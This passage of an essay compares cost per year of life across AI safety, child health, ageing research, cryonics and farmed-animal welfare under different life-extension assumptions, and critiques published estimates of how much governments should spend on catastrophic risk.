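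But if a cure might come at any time, even a short extension becomes more valuable. Suppose a cure has a 10% chance of arriving during the next 50 years, spread evenly, and everyone alive at that point benefits. Each extra year of survival then adds a 0.2% chance of gaining about 1,360 years, so it is worth 3.7 years instead of one. The 80-year-old's eight years are then worth about 30, and the ratio stays close to five or six.

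The effect is clearest within global health. Suppose a donor is indifferent between saving a five-year-old in Zambia and giving a year's income to each of five families in Kenya. If the child has a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, the value of saving the child roughly triples, while the money does about as much good as before. The donor should now save the child. The same reasoning favours nets and vaccines over programmes that mainly raise incomes or prevent anaemia, except to the extent that those programmes also prevent deaths. A donor who assumes long lives when assessing AI risk should therefore also shift global health spending toward preventing deaths.

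### Ageing research and cryonics

If most of the value of a life comes from the chance of curing ageing, anything that raises this chance competes with preventing catastrophe. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that a survivor gets 1,400 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds about 1.8 expected years per person. Raising the survivor's chance by one point, through better treatments or wider access, adds about 12 years, or seven times as much. The two gains become equal only when a survivor's chance of a long life reaches about 87%.

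The comparison leaves out the cost of gaining a percentage point on either side, and the two costs may differ enormously. Still, the comparison is awkward for someone who cites a modest p to promote safety work, because a modest p is what makes efforts to raise it so valuable. Those efforts would include ageing research, faster trials and plans to get treatments to poor countries.

A break-even calculation is more useful than a guess at what ageing research costs. About 100,000 people die every day of causes related to ageing. If a cure has a 10% chance of arriving and would give each of them 1,360 extra years, bringing it forward by one day adds about 13.6 million expected years. If that day cost $1 billion, each year of life would cost $74. Saving a child for $4,500 costs $23 per year of life when the calculation includes the child's own 10% chance of gaining the extra years. Ageing research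 would therefore add more years of life per dollar than saving children if $1 billion brought a cure forward by more than about three days.

Nobody knows whether funding ageing research now would bring a cure sooner, because the cure that people expect from AI might depend very little on what biologists learn in the next few years. Money would probably matter most for work that AI cannot easily speed up, such as long animal studies, reliable measures of ageing and agreements with regulators. It would also matter if advanced AI took much longer than expected. A cure found by other means would make AI safety more valuable, because a catastrophe would then destroy longer lives.

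Cryonics compares less favourably. Providers charge roughly $30,000 to more than $200,000 to preserve a person. If the cheapest option gave a 5% chance of revival and 1,400 further years, it would add 70 expected years at about $430 each, 18 times the cost of a year through child health. At the same odds, preservation would have to cost less than about $1,600 per person to compete. The 5% is generous, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain and many biologists doubt that the procedure keeps what matters. Someone spending their own money might still reasonably choose cryonics.

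Without the assumption of longer lives, neither ageing research nor preserving people for later revival competes with other causes. Preserving someone who would be revived in an aged body has little point, and ageing research would have to be justified by ordinary gains in health. The assumption therefore does more to create new priorities than to settle the choice between malaria nets and AI safety. A near-termist who adopts it to defend AI safety may find that an advocate of ageing research can use it more effectively.

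Each of these causes can be credited with the full 1,400 years for the person it helps, because someone has to survive malaria, AI and ageing to live that long. Valuing each cause separately in this way is right when choosing where to spend the next dollar, but adding up the benefits of all three would count the same life three times.

### How much governments should spend without longer lives

Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, while American agencies value one at about $10 million. A cause can therefore be well worth a government's money and still rank below nets for a donor. The argument that governments should spend more on AI safety has to meet a much less demanding standard than a donor's, and it does so without any assumption about ageing.

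In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine published estimates to put the risk at 1.85% over ten years. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

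An American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill about five-ninths of Americans. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If it comes after ten years and the government discounts at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

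They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. This result doesn't depend on life extension or future generations, but it does assume that the package works. The thousandth is a judgement that they illustrate but do not measure.

The numbers look much less favourable to a donor. On the cautious assumption, the package saves 5 million people worldwide at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by half a percentage point and a catastrophe would kill 9 billion, the cost falls to about $9,000 per life. One of the two authors has since argued that $9,000 would save about two people from malaria. A critic answered that a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, could surely cut AI risk by one percentage point, at only $325 per life. The author replied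 that such estimates have to be "a little vibes-based", because there is so little evidence of how much any spending reduces the risk.

The package is also a poor guide to the cost-effectiveness of AI safety, because only about $10 billion of its roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for AI, and most of the rest is for biological threats. If the AI measures supplied a tenth of the cautious 0.1-point cut in risk, they would avert deaths at about $12,000 each. If they supplied half, the cost would be about $2,400 each. Whether or not longer lives are counted, AI safety would beat child health at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

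Jones asks the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In the model, the best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk, how much of it money can remove, and what people's remaining lives are worth. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which is removable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In a March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The average over 10 million simulations with different inputs is 8.1%, and in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or the spending does little.

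The draft's largest numbers appear to contain an error of scale. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. After discounting, a remaining life at the end of the decade is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is only about 0.4 of a year's consumption. The model seems to compare spending measured in decades with a value of life measured in years. With consistent units, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

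The main conclusion still holds if the risk is higher. On the corrected calculation, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, which is the lower of the two median answers Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, and the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. So a purely selfish society that believes the researchers should spend heavily on AI safety, while one that puts the risk at 1% should spend much less than the draft suggests.

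Longer lives could change the answer when the risk is low. A 10% chance of 1,400 years of life would multiply the value of remaining life by 4.4 if later years count fully, which would raise the return on the first dollar from 42 cents to about $1.85. But the official value of life is based on the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs and what they pay for products such as smoke alarms, and most people do not behave as though they expect to live for centuries. A government that added those centuries would be replacing its citizens' valuation with its own. At a 3% annual discount rate, the same 10% chance would add only about 4% for someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years. Jones's $10 million baseline leaves out any benefits from AI, but the simulations let the value rise to $15 million, partly to allow for longer lives.

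*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove AI risk, even at the low probabilities associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But that planner values consumption over an endless future, so the result cannot show how much people alive today should pay for their own sake.

### The ranking under three assumptions

The table compares causes by their cost per year of human life, or the equivalent for animals. Modest life extension means a 40% chance of 20 extra years for everyone, and radical life extension means a 10% chance of 1,400-year lives. AI safety has two cost estimates because the cost per death averted is so uncertain. The estimate for ageing research is based on the assumption that $1 billion brings a treatment one day closer, and the estimate for cryonics on a 5% chance of revival for $30,000.

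| Cause | No life extension | Modest | Radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animal welfare (2022 estimate) | 1st, $7.50 | 1st, $7.50 | 2nd, $7.50 |
| AI safety at $375 per death averted | 2nd, $9.40 | 2nd, $7.80 | 1st, $2.10 |
| Child health at $4,500 per life | 3rd, $75 | 3rd, $66 | 3rd, $23 |
| AI safety at $9,000 per death averted | 4th, $225 | 4th, $190 | 4th, $51 |
| Ageing research | Not applicable | 5th, $1,250 | 5th, $74 |
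| Cryonics | Not applicable | 6th, $10,000 | 6th, $430 |

AI safety and child health keep the same order in every column. If AI safety is cheap, it already ranks ahead of child health on ordinary lifespans, and if it costs $9,000 per death averted, it ranks behind even with radical life extension. Comparing the radical figure for expensive AI safety, $51, with the ordinary figure for child health, $75, would wrongly reverse the order. The only change at the top is that AI safety and farmed animals swap places, which would not happen if animal suffering counted for ten times as much.

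The higher marginal cost of global health has a larger effect on the ranking than counting longer lives consistently. If an additional global health grant now saves a life for $12,000 instead of $4,500, the highest cost at which AI safety is the better buy rises from $3,000 to $8,000 on ordinary lifespans. Radical life extension then raises it to about $10,900. Someone who estimates the cost of AI safety at $9,000 would switch to it in that last case, though most of the rise in the threshold would have come from the higher cost of global health.

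Uncertainty about tractability, meaning how much risk a given amount of money removes, is far larger than either effect. Varying p and L across the range the medical evidence supports, from a 1% chance of 250 years to a 30% chance of 1,400, changes the value of averting an AI death, relative to averting a child's, from 0.68 to 0.97. Estimates of the cost of averting an AI death differ by a factor of hundreds. An older model of AI safety spending gave costs from $16 to $12,000 per life saved in the present generation. The 2022 estimate for AI, about $9 per year of life, is around a thousand times lower than Lewis's mean for extinction risk overall.

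*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* uses a model that requires an estimate of how much the risk falls each time cumulative research effort doubles. The author found no measurements of this and used 5%, based on a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%. According to the author, whether a field of about 1,100 people cuts the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on this number.

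It is not even certain that AI safety work reduces the risk. A reader of the same post argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Counting longer lives doesn't resolve that worry, because it multiplies the harm from a project that raises the risk as much as the benefit from one that lowers it. If a project has a 60% chance of removing some amount of risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. A donor choosing between nets and AI safety would learn more from finding out whether a particular project is that uncertain than from a better estimate of how long people might live.
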